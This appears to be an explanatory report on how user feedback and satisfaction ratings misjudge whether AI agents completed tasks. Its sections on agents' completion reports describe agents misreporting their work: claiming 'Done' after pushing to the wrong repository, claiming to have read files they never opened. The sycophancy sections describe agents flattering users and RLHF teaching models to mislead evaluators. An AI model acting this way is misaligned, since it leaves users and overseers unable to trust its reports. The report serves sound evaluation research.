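Users of AI assistants often show that something is wrong without reporting it. In 40,000 sessions examined in *UXBench* (2026), users clicked the dislike button 65 times. They repeated a request 10,337 times and rephrased one 4,773 times, or more than 230 second attempts for every dislike. The researchers found these attempts by looking for wording very close to the previous request and had a language model check the matches. Some second attempts are harmless, such as when a user wants another version of a poem. But even if nine out of ten were harmless, the remaining 1,500 or so would outnumber the dislikes by 23 to one.

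Surveys of the general public can reach customers who ignored the company's own survey. Qualtrics surveyed more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries for *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025). Only 29% said they tell the company directly after a bad experience, and another 30% said they tell no one, up nine points since 2021. These answers cover service both with and without AI. They are also self-reports, and Qualtrics sells tools for collecting customer feedback, so it benefits if companies worry about customers who stay silent.

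The "failure" in the report's title refers to customers seeing no benefit, which doesn't always mean that the agent failed to solve their problem. Nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service said they saw no benefit from it. A customer whose flight the agent changed correctly might say this if phoning would have been just as quick. Another might see a benefit in getting an instant reply at midnight even though the agent didn't solve her problem.

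Qualtrics' *The future of customer service* (2026) reports on 7,001 people who described their most recent contact with customer service. Those whose issue was unresolved gave an average satisfaction rating of 2.83, on what appears to be a five-point scale. So people who know their problem remains tend to give low ratings when asked. This finding doesn't apply to customers who never answer, or to those who wrongly think the agent succeeded.

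### Checking whether customers come back

The most practical way to check what a customer's silence means is to see whether they contact the company again about the same problem. Fin does this in a limited way by reversing a charge when the customer returns to the conversation. That rule doesn't cover a customer who phones instead, so a company has to match its chat records with its calls and emails.

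Raw repeat contacts also need interpreting. In the invented month, 6,500 customers would count as resolved under Fin's rules because they went silent. Suppose that 1,300 of them, or 20%, contact the airline about the same booking within a week. The agent's success rate for the 6,500 could be higher or lower than 80%, because some customers with a correctly changed flight will call about a receipt, and some with an unchanged flight won't notice for a month.

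The airline can allow for both by checking the bookings of a random sample of customers. Suppose the check shows that 5% of customers whose task succeeded make contact again within the week, compared with 50% of those whose task failed. The formula for correcting wrong answers then gives a failure rate of (20% − 5%) / (50% − 5%), or 33%. About 2,170 of the 6,500 assumed resolutions would be failures, two-thirds more than the 1,300 repeat contacts suggest.

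Customers can also get help where the airline can't see them. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 3,566 customers and found that they were about three times more likely to have used an outside tool such as ChatGPT in their most recent service interaction than the company's own chatbot. The survey doesn't show how many used the outside tool because a company's agent had failed. But if an airline's agent fails and the customer asks ChatGPT how to change her flight, then changes it herself on the airline's website, the airline will see a correct booking and no repeat contact, and may count the agent's conversation as a success.

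### How easily users can reach a human

A company can raise its agent's resolution rate by making its human support staff harder to reach. In the invented month, 2,500 of the 10,000 conversations ended in a handover. Suppose the company moves the "talk to a person" button behind two more menus, and 800 of those customers leave the chat and call instead. The agent changes no more flights than before, but some measures rise and others fall.

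| Measure | Button easy to find | Button hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with no handover | 75% | 83% |
| Resolutions under Fin's rules | 73.5% | 81.5% |
| Yes answers to the resolution question | 85% | 79% |

The second row assumes that the agent gave all 800 people an answer before they left, so they would add nearly $800 to the company's bill. The third assumes that 80 of them answer the survey and all say no. If none of them answered, the survey result would stay at 85% and nothing in the chat data would reveal the problem, although the airline would receive 800 more phone calls.

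Easy access to a human can inflate the agent's reported success rate. The customers most likely to say no leave for a human before the agent asks its survey question, so the answers come mainly from those it helped. If the company also sends the survey after a handover, a customer may say yes because an employee fixed her booking. The company has to report those answers separately to measure how well the agent itself performs.

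A handover does not always mean the agent failed, since some people ask for a human straight away. In Gartner's survey, 87% of customers said a company using generative AI for service must offer a way to reach a human, although half said the technology made their interactions easier. Those unwilling to use AI most often said that being able to switch to a human might change their minds. A visible button for reaching a human could therefore bring in more users, including some with harder problems, and lower the agent's success rate while the service as a whole improves.

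The effect can also grow over time. According to Gartner, customers who have several failed attempts with AI before reaching a person are less likely to use that tool again. If they phone next time, the agent's conversations will no longer include their problems. The agent's success rate could then rise from month to month just because the people it failed to help stopped using it.

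## Whether users can tell that the task was done

A user can answer a survey honestly and still be wrong about whether an AI agent did what she asked. If an airline's agent says it has moved her flight, she may not have checked the booking. If it says it has issued a refund, the money may take a week to reach her account. If it calculates the compensation she is owed for a delay, she may not know the rules well enough to spot a mistake. In any of these cases, a false claim of success from the agent can make her more likely to misjudge the outcome.

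### Rating an agent before and after checking

*PersonaCUABench* measures how much a user's verdict changes after seeing the result. It has 74 tasks for agents that operate a web browser. In 38 of them, the agent looks for information on live websites. In the other 36, it takes an action, such as ordering food or sending an email, on a copy of a real site. A language model plays the user. It receives the original task and a personal profile, writes the request in that person's own words, and answers the agent's questions. Nine models were tested as the agent. Each did every task five times, four times for different users and once from the original instruction, for a total of 3,330 runs.

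After each run, the simulated user saw the agent's final message and the open browser tabs. It rated its satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether it thought the agent had done what it asked. For tasks that involved changing a website, the researchers then showed the simulated user what had changed and asked again.

The agent failed an action task in 800 runs with these users. The average rating of failed action runs fell from 3.55 before the check to 2.39 after it, and the share that users judged done fell from 56% to 27%. A survey sent as soon as the agent finished would therefore have recorded more than half of these failures as successes. The before and after figures don't cover exactly the same runs, because only some action tasks change a site.

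Part of the drop comes from runs in which the agent stopped at the user's request, rather than from users discovering failures. These made up 11.2% of the 1,230 runs in which the agent scored lower than the same model had on the original instruction. In one, a simulated user wanted to hire a freelancer but told the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. The agent prepared the offer and left it unsent, and the automatic check recorded a failure because the original task was to send it. Users at first rated the task as done in 62% of these runs, but in only 7% after seeing that the site hadn't changed. They still had the original instruction, which called for the final step, and they seem to have judged the agent by that instead of by their own request, so the first rating is the better one for these runs.

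Without the requested stops, 205 action runs that lost points remain. They give a cleaner picture of what checking does.

| Agent's final message | Runs | Judged done before the check | Judged done after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported the outcome | 75 | 55% | 33% |
| Accurate | 130 | 41% | 24% |
| All | 205 | 46% | 27% |

Misleading messages made users more likely to accept a failure, but about 53 of the roughly 94 failures that users wrongly accepted at first came with an accurate message. Perhaps those messages described what the agent had done without making it obvious that something was missing. Results for individual models show a similar pattern. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, misreported the outcome in only 6% of the action runs where it lost points, but users still judged 58% of its failed action runs to be done (a figure that includes requested stops).

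All these users were language models, and people only partly agreed with them. Two human annotators rated 990 runs on 22 of the tasks. Before the check, each gave the same rating as the simulated user about 37% of the time and came within one point of it about 79% of the time. After the check, they came within one point about 65% of the time. Two people picking ratings at random on a five-point scale would do so 52% of the time. The simulated users weren't very consistent either. The simulated user hiring a freelancer gave 5 out of 5 to one model that stopped before sending the offer, and 2 out of 5 to another model that did the same.

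Real users may also change their minds after looking, but the benchmark is a poor guide to how many would. The annotators agreed less with the simulated users than with a separate LLM judge that rated the runs from outside the conversation. The judge's ratings barely separated successful action runs from failed ones (an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance), so real people may notice even fewer failures than the simulated users did.

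### What experienced developers thought had happened

The best-known evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them comes from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI use on each one.

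Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a reduction of 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the developers could use AI.

This is a different mistake from thinking that a failed task succeeded. The developers could test their code, and another developer usually reviewed it. But they couldn't see how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they had to guess. The trial is therefore most relevant to survey questions that require the same guess, such as "Did the agent save you time?" It also shows that experts doing careful, paid work on familiar projects can still get even the direction of an effect wrong.

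The measured times also came from the developers, who reported how long they spent on each task. But reporting the minutes spent on one task is easier than estimating the effect of AI over months, and the researchers had screen recordings of much of the work.

METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined them.

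| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. Some developers declined to take part in the follow-up study because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The study therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

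The update doesn't give an average of the developers' estimates to compare with the new measurements, so we can't tell whether their judgment had improved. A developer who always answered "20% less time" would have been badly wrong in early 2025 and roughly right a year later, even though their judgment hadn't improved.

Self-reported gains have meanwhile grown. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was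 confident that both had overstated their gains.

Sometimes a user's estimate is wrong because someone else has to deal with the problems the work causes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the analytics company Faros AI gathered from 22,000 developers. Individual developers' gains persisted, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change all grew several times faster than those gains. A developer surveyed when she finished her code wouldn't know about an incident it caused a month later.

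### Faults that take expertise to see

Insecure code often runs normally, so a programmer can test it and still miss the flaw. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe that their code was secure. If the researchers had only asked participants how secure their code was, they would have concluded that the assistant helped.

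The damage to security may vary a lot. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) contrasts this result with an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, in which people writing C code with AI suggestions produced only 10% more security bugs. Both experiments used assistants far weaker than today's. Users' misplaced confidence is more likely to remain a problem, because a stronger assistant doesn't make users better at recognizing security flaws.

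Training can make wrong answers harder to recognize. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve of. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that human evaluators approved a model's wrong answers more often after RLHF.

The researchers then trained a model by rewarding only correct answers. Its answers became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the model had learned to give the right answer without learning to explain it convincingly, so evaluators often said they were unsure. On the programming task, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the answers were correct. Approval of wrong answers also rose much less than after training on human approval. Training a new version of an agent on human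 approval could therefore increase how often users wrongly say that a task was done.

### When the agent says it has finished

Coding agents usually end their work with a short report, and many programmers use it to decide whether to look any further. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 such reports from real sessions with the records of what the agents had done, and found that 37% contained at least one unfaithful claim. This figure is not a task failure rate, because some of the claims were about minor details and others went further than the evidence without necessarily being false.

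Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. In one case, a user wanted changes added to a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). The agent merged the code, passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project. The user found out only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

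The passing tests in that case were real, which is partly why such reports are convincing. In another session, an agent reported that a fix was live and that the service was healthy. The service was healthy but still running the old version.

Users who notice that an agent has made a false claim tend to be unhappy about it. In sessions where users had challenged a claim, 40% of the messages that Yang and colleagues examined expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in other sessions. A survey would probably pick up many of these failures, but it is less likely to pick up false claims that nobody challenges.

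Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 coding sessions for objections from developers and found 16,118 problems that developers had objected to. In 23% of these problems, the agent had misreported its own work. Problems became less frequent over time, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. Among problems with a visible resolution, the agent corrected itself unprompted in only 3% and after the developer objected in 91%.

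The two studies together give a rough idea of how many misreports go unchallenged. Both use SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions. Tang and colleagues used 5,785 of its sessions, and Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of the objections to misreporting found in them. Even if every objection came from a different session, only 21% of sessions would contain one. But when Yang and colleagues examined at most one report from each of 500 random sessions, they found an unfaithful claim in 162, or 32%. If both figures are right, at least a third of the sessions with an unfaithful claim contain no recorded objection to one. Some developers in those sessions may have noticed the problem and fixed it without saying so, or not cared, and the search for objections will have missed a few.

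A document review is even harder to check, because a user who wants to know whether the agent read everything may have to inspect its logs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files, such as a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a billing service. The task was always feasible, and a file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs.

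What the agents said about those incomplete reviews varied:

| Agent's report of an incomplete review | Share |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed to have read everything | 53% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 27% |
| Admitted the gap | 20% |

The share that were misleading, through either a false claim or an omission, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed the defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

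An agent may also report success because a website gave it false information. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes tests in which researchers altered websites' responses. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return on a shopping site, received a forged success message and ended the task without checking the order's status. Four of the six agents that worked from page text declared the task complete in at least 99% of the altered runs, and 54–85% of those runs had failed. The researchers made these tasks difficult on purpose, so everyday failure rates should be lower. But a customer who reads "your return has been submitted" can't tell whether the agent checked.

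False claims of success seem to be rarer when the user can check the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, nearly half of the failed airline and retail conversations ended with a false claim of success, but only 3% of the failed telecom ones did. The telecom tasks include fixing problems with a customer's device, and the simulated customer can check the device and tell the agent if nothing has changed. Telecom was the only set of tasks like this, and it also differed from the others in other ways, so the customer's ability to check may not fully explain the difference. The result is still a good reason for an agent to ask the user whether the problem is fixed before closing a case.

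### Whether people notice

Studies of whether people notice an agent's hidden mistakes are small, but they consistently show that people miss many of them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an agent whose output could be correct, visibly broken or wrong in a way that was hard to see. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the defect, while others saw evidence of it but misread it.

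Showing users an agent's work more clearly can help them find errors faster, but it may also make them more confident when they wrongly report that a task succeeded. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a clearer display of the steps an agent had taken on a computer. The 12 participants found errors faster with it, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had been right.

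People can mistake a visible error for success if they are unsure what the goal was. In one video used in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), a robot that was clearing up put a reusable thermos in the trash and left a disposable plastic bottle on the table. Of the people who watched it, 42% judged the run a success.

Users can also be generous when they know something went wrong. The first-time users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) were charitable towards agents even when tasks failed, possibly because the technology was new to them. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), an interview study, describes a small-business owner who asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It told her several times that it was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using AI because she felt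 it had helped her so much overall. She might have given a good score in a survey while she was waiting, because she believed the chatbot, and even the day after, out of gratitude.

### When to ask

The right time to ask depends on when the user can find out what happened, which varies enormously between tasks.

| Task | When the user can tell | When to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Password reset | At the next login, often within a minute | After she has logged in |
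| Booking change | When she opens the booking | While showing her the current booking |
| Refund | When the money arrives, often days later | After the date it was due |
| Code fix | When she tests it, though some faults appear only in use | After testing, and again some weeks later |
| Tax form | When the tax authority responds, perhaps months later | After the response, with an expert checking a sample |

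A user who has just reset her password can try it, so if she immediately says the reset worked, that is good evidence. The company can also see whether she logged in, so it may not need to ask her. By contrast, a user who has just received a completed tax form can tell only that it looks complete. Asking her later may not help. If the agent missed a deduction, the tax authority may accept the form without comment, and she will overpay without ever learning of the mistake. Only someone who knows the tax rules can check for missed deductions.

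Surveying users too early can also lead them to report failures that didn't happen. If a refund takes five days to arrive and the survey is sent after one day, a customer who checks her bank statement won't see the refund and may say the task failed, even though the agent did everything correctly.

Fewer people answer a later survey, because they forget or lose interest, but those who do are better informed, so each answer is more useful. In the earlier example, 95% of users say yes after a success and 40% say yes after a failure. If asking a week later cut the second figure to 20%, a 10-point rise in the agent's true success rate would raise the share of yes answers by 7.5 points instead of 5.5. With the true rate at 82%, about 640 later answers would then give as precise a corrected success rate as 1,000 immediate ones. The company could therefore lose about a third of its answers without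 losing precision, provided it knows both error rates and the people who drop out are no different from those who stay.

Customers are also more likely to check the result if asked "Does your booking now show Thursday?" than if asked "Was your issue resolved?", which they can answer by repeating what the agent told them. An "I don't know yet" option would spare customers from guessing, and the company could ask those who choose it again later. If a customer told the agent to stop before the last step, the question should be about what she asked for, so that a correct stop doesn't count as a failure.

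A company that keeps its immediate survey can test how far to trust it by asking some of the same customers again two weeks later. If 200 customers say yes straight after the chat and 30 of them then say no, up to 15% of the early yeses were probably premature, although a few customers may have changed their answer for unrelated reasons, such as the airline cancelling the new flight. The second survey won't catch mistakes that customers still haven't discovered, so tasks like the tax form would also need the expert's check.

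## Whether pleasing answers earn higher ratings

Even a user who knows exactly what an AI agent did may rate it on something other than whether it completed the task, such as whether it agreed with her. AI systems often agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism, which researchers call sycophancy. If agreement raises ratings whether or not the task succeeds, a company could improve its agent's score without the agent completing more tasks.

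Suppose users give an average of 4.5 out of 5 when an agent completes their task and 3 when it fails. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks then averages 0.8 × 4.5 + 0.2 × 3, or 4.2. Another agent completes only 60%, but it tells users more often that they are right, which adds 0.3 points to every rating. Its average is 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.3, which is also 4.2. The bonus for agreement has hidden a 20-point difference in success. The general rule is:

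hidden difference in success rate = agreement bonus / (average rating of successes − average rating of failures)

The bonus for pleasing answers therefore hides larger differences in success rate when users can't tell successes from failures. In PersonaCUABench, simulated users lowered their average rating of failed tasks from 3.55 to 2.39 after seeing the result. If successes were rated 4.5 both times, a 0.3-point bonus would hide a 32-percentage-point difference in success rate before users saw the result, but only a 14-percentage-point difference afterward.

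Several experiments have measured how much people reward agreement, though mostly with chatbots that give advice or discuss opinions.

### Taking the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments about conflicts between people. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in one of four stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all four cases, the forum's users had judged that the poster behaved badly, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a rewritten version that took the forum's view. In the other experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half the chatbots had instructions to treat the participant's behavior as justified, and half as unjustified.

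In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the supportive answers about 9% higher. They also trusted the supportive AI 6% to 9% more and gave a 13% higher rating for how likely they were to use it again. The final version of the paper, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), adds an experiment with 801 people, some of whom believed a person had written the answer. Participants again rated supportive answers higher, and the difference in rated quality across all three experiments was roughly 9% to 15%.

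In the live chats, the advantage was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. A bonus of that size hid a 20-point difference in the invented example.

For the forum stories, the reply that received the higher rating was the one most of the forum would have called bad advice. The live chats are less clear, because some participants may have been in the right and the supportive AI may have deserved its rating. But it supported participants regardless of the facts, and those who received this support were afterward about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends.

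Participants didn't seem to recognize the support as bias. They described the supportive AI as objective or fair about as often as they did the disapproving one. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) mentions a similar earlier result, in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared supportive replies only with disapproving ones. Some of the 9% difference could come from people marking down replies that said they had behaved badly, rather than marking up replies that agreed with them. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral version, and they note that people often took neutral replies as support anyway.

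In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to discuss a personal situation briefly with three unlabelled AIs. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the one that agreed, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were more likely than those who picked another AI to say that their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

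Another of their experiments suggests that the wording of a survey question affects how much agreement raises ratings. Of the 391 people who talked to either the agreeing or the neutral AI, those with the agreeing one rated it higher for emotional support, for recognizing their strengths and for making them feel certain. Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives were about the same. Yet when people used the AIs for three weeks in a larger study, they consistently rated conversations with the agreeing one as more helpful. "Helpful" is probably broad enough to include feeling understood. A company that asks "How helpful was the agent?" may therefore reward agreement more than one that asks whether the agent gave customers the information they needed.

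### More flattery than the default

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether a company could keep raising its ratings by making a chatbot more and more agreeable. They used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy first and disagree respectfully when appropriate, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The default version had no special instructions.

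The researchers tested each version on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about which people often hold false beliefs, with a simulated user who kept arguing for a different answer. Separately, 200 people each talked with one version about three policy topics, such as a four-day workweek, and rated that version on five-point scales.

| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction, compared with accuracy-first version |
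|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | n/a |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.52 |

All four versions scored 53% to 54% on an ordinary knowledge test in which no user pushed back. The instructions therefore changed how easily the model gave in to pushback but had little effect on its accuracy otherwise.

Users were clearly less satisfied with the accuracy-first version. In the invented example, a gap of 0.64 points could hide a 43-point difference in success. But neither sycophantic version scored higher than the default, so the study detected no benefit from extra flattery. This is probably because the default was already very agreeable. On three sets of opinion questions, it took the user's side 72% to 80% of the time, whereas a model that ignored the user's opinion would do so about half the time. Cheng and colleagues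 similarly found that 11 widely used models sided with the poster in an average of 51% of the cases where the forum had judged the poster wrong.

If flattery raises ratings only up to a ceiling, and ordinary models have reached it, flattery may not much distort a comparison between two agents built on similar models. It would matter more if one company trained its agent to correct customers and a competitor didn't, because the more honest agent's ratings could fall. However, each version had only about 50 users, so Naveed and Fain could have missed a small further gain from flattery.

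Naveed and Fain's results don't show that people preferred wrong answers, because the accuracy figures come from a benchmark and the satisfaction ratings come from discussions of topics with no correct answer. The accuracy-first version may also have seemed cold, since users gave it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. The study didn't vary tone and agreement separately, so it can't show which of the two lowered the accuracy-first version's ratings. Few people enjoy losing confidence in a weak argument, even though it can be useful, and users' confidence in their opinion fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version, compared with 3.6% of those with the default.

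In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and one about a noisy neighbor, and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. A language model then graded the emails from 0 to 5. Revision raised the scores by about 0.3 points on average, and the final quality did not differ detectably between the versions. This doesn't show that users marked down the accuracy-first version for equally good work, because the satisfaction ratings came from different users in the policy discussions. The emails may also have been too simple for honest feedback to help much more than flattery.

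### Agreement that people see through

Two other studies did separate tone from agreement. In the experiment with forum stories, Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a warm, friendly style and a neutral, machine-like one. The style did not significantly affect how participants rated the reply's quality, but they gave higher ratings to replies that took their side.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), 224 people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot for about six minutes. The chatbot either adopted their opinion or kept giving both sides, and it either praised them or stayed neutral in tone. They then rated on a seven-point scale how authentic it seemed.

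| | Praised the user | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the user's opinion | 3.55 | 4.09 |
| Gave both sides | 4.03 | 3.71 |

Adopting the user's opinion made the chatbot seem more authentic when its tone was neutral, but less authentic when it was also full of praise. The researchers' analysis linked higher perceived authenticity to more trust. Several people who got both praise and agreement complained, and one compared the chatbot to a "yes man". A man who got agreement in a neutral tone thought the chatbot agreed because he was making good points. This suggests that agreement is most likely to inflate a rating when it doesn't look like flattery. The evidence about tone is fairly weak, though, because participants barely noticed the difference, rating the praising chatbot 4.97 out of 7 for qualities such as warmth and the neutral one 4.81.

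Constant agreement can also make people trust a chatbot less. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They guessed each answer before giving a final one. In between, they had to consult a chatbot on the first question and could choose whether to consult it on the other two. Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout. Only 29 of the 50 whose chatbot had instructions to agree with them did the same, even though following it usually meant keeping their own guess.

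Carro told half of each group the correct answer after each question. Among people with the agreeable chatbot, reported trust fell significantly only in the half that learned the correct answers. But of the 16 people in the other half who followed the agreeable chatbot throughout, 15 said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate.

Carro acknowledges that the chatbot's agreement in this study was highly exaggerated, and the study excluded 70 people (41% of participants) because they hadn't followed instructions or their chatbot wasn't sycophantic enough. Sycophancy would be much harder to notice in an airline's agent that accepts a customer's mistaken account of the refund rules once in a polite conversation.

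### Ratings of real conversations

AI companies often ask people to pick the better of two answers, partly to collect training data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzes one such dataset from Anthropic to find which features of an answer predict that people will prefer it. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors, though people also favored truthful answers.

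*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a newer analysis of three collections, including Anthropic's, suggests that the effect is smaller. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. If a customer correctly says that her ticket is refundable, an agent that agrees is accurate and deserves the better rating. A company that tries to remove the boost that agreement gives its scores should therefore avoid penalizing its agent for agreeing with customers who are right.

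The best evidence from people using a product comes from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude. *Who's in Charge?* examines more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. A language model flagged interactions that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In some of these, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it told users that someone in their life was "toxic" or wrote romantic messages for them to send word for word.

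The researchers then looked for conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened, and compared their share of thumbs up with the average for all rated conversations.

| What Claude might distort | Thumbs up when there was a risk | Thumbs up when there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
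| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Users sometimes came back to say they regretted sending a message that Claude wrote. Those who had adopted a false belief mostly still held it, so they had no reason to complain.

Part of the drop comes from how the researchers identified these cases. The signs that Claude had distorted someone's values or actions often included an expression of regret, and a person who has just written "it wasn't me" about a message she sent is unlikely to click thumbs up. The researchers also couldn't see how the same users would have rated a less accommodating answer. Someone who asks for a finished message may be satisfied simply because Claude wrote it. These ratings are good evidence that users often approve of conversations that could harm them, but they don't measure how much agreeing with users raises ratings.

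The same researchers also tested a scoring model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment. Choosing the highest-scoring answers didn't substantially change the share that took over the user's judgment. So the scoring model didn't show the strong preference for such answers that the thumbs ratings might suggest, but it didn't reliably discourage them either.

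### Debugging with a chatbot that agrees

An experiment can show whether agreement makes up for failure only if it measures both the result and the ratings on the same task. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to repair two programs that made predictions from data, such as whether a wine was good. The researchers had planted four faults in each program. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program and could see how well it was predicting.

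Students worked on one program with a chatbot instructed to support their ideas, even wrong ones, and on the other with a chatbot that lacked those instructions and tended to correct them. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and did about equally well on general computer science questions. On average, students achieved 49.3% of the possible improvement in the program's predictions with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one. The 4.8% was not significantly better than leaving the program unchanged.

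| Students' rating | Difference between the chatbots |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is helpful | Not significant |
| I can rely on the chatbot | Not significant |
| I enjoyed using the chatbot | Not significant |
| The program improved significantly | Higher with the corrective chatbot |

Students did not rate the sycophantic chatbot detectably lower despite its worse results, so a company that asked only whether the chatbot was helpful would have missed a tenfold difference in results. Students may have rated the chatbots without much regard for the result, or they may have rewarded the sycophantic one for its agreement by about as much as they penalized it for the poor outcome. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, so it doesn't prove that agreement raised ratings.

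The interviews offer some reasons. Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) either noticed no difference between the chatbots or described one unrelated to agreement. One student who did worse with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own questions. Another wrongly believed that a program didn't have a particular fault. When the corrective chatbot said it did, the student ignored the advice and rated that chatbot low for reliability. If customers react the same way, an agent could get a worse rating for correctly telling a customer that she has misunderstood her ticket.

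Answers to the question about the program itself favored the corrective chatbot, probably because students could see the program's results on the screen. This fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that agreeing with users did not raise ratings of practical advice, and it is another reason to ask about the result rather than the agent. With the corrective chatbot, students also reported significantly more help in considering alternative ideas and more engagement in the task. But with only 24 students and eight survey questions, these three differences (p = 0.02 to 0.04) are fairly weak evidence. With so few students, the study could also have missed modest differences in helpfulness or enjoyment.

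The setup probably made sycophancy more harmful than it usually is. Students had to write down their theories before they started, and the researchers encouraged them to ask about those theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot plenty of mistaken theories to support. A student who only asked what was wrong with the program would have given it less to agree with.

### When a support agent has something to agree with

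Agreement matters more when a user makes a claim that might be wrong than when she is mostly giving an instruction. If a customer asks an airline's agent to move her flight to Thursday, the agent has little chance to flatter her opinions. It has more chance if she says that her fare includes free changes, that the airline owes her compensation for a delay, or that a website fault made her payment fail. Models often give in to such claims. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* describes a study in which simple statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led seven families of models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average.

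An airline customer may give an agent five stars for saying "You're right, you should get that money back," even if the airline later rejects her claim, but only two for explaining the rules correctly. A company can limit this problem by looking separately at ratings from conversations in which the agent had to refuse or correct the customer, since an overall average mixes them with simple requests such as seat changes.

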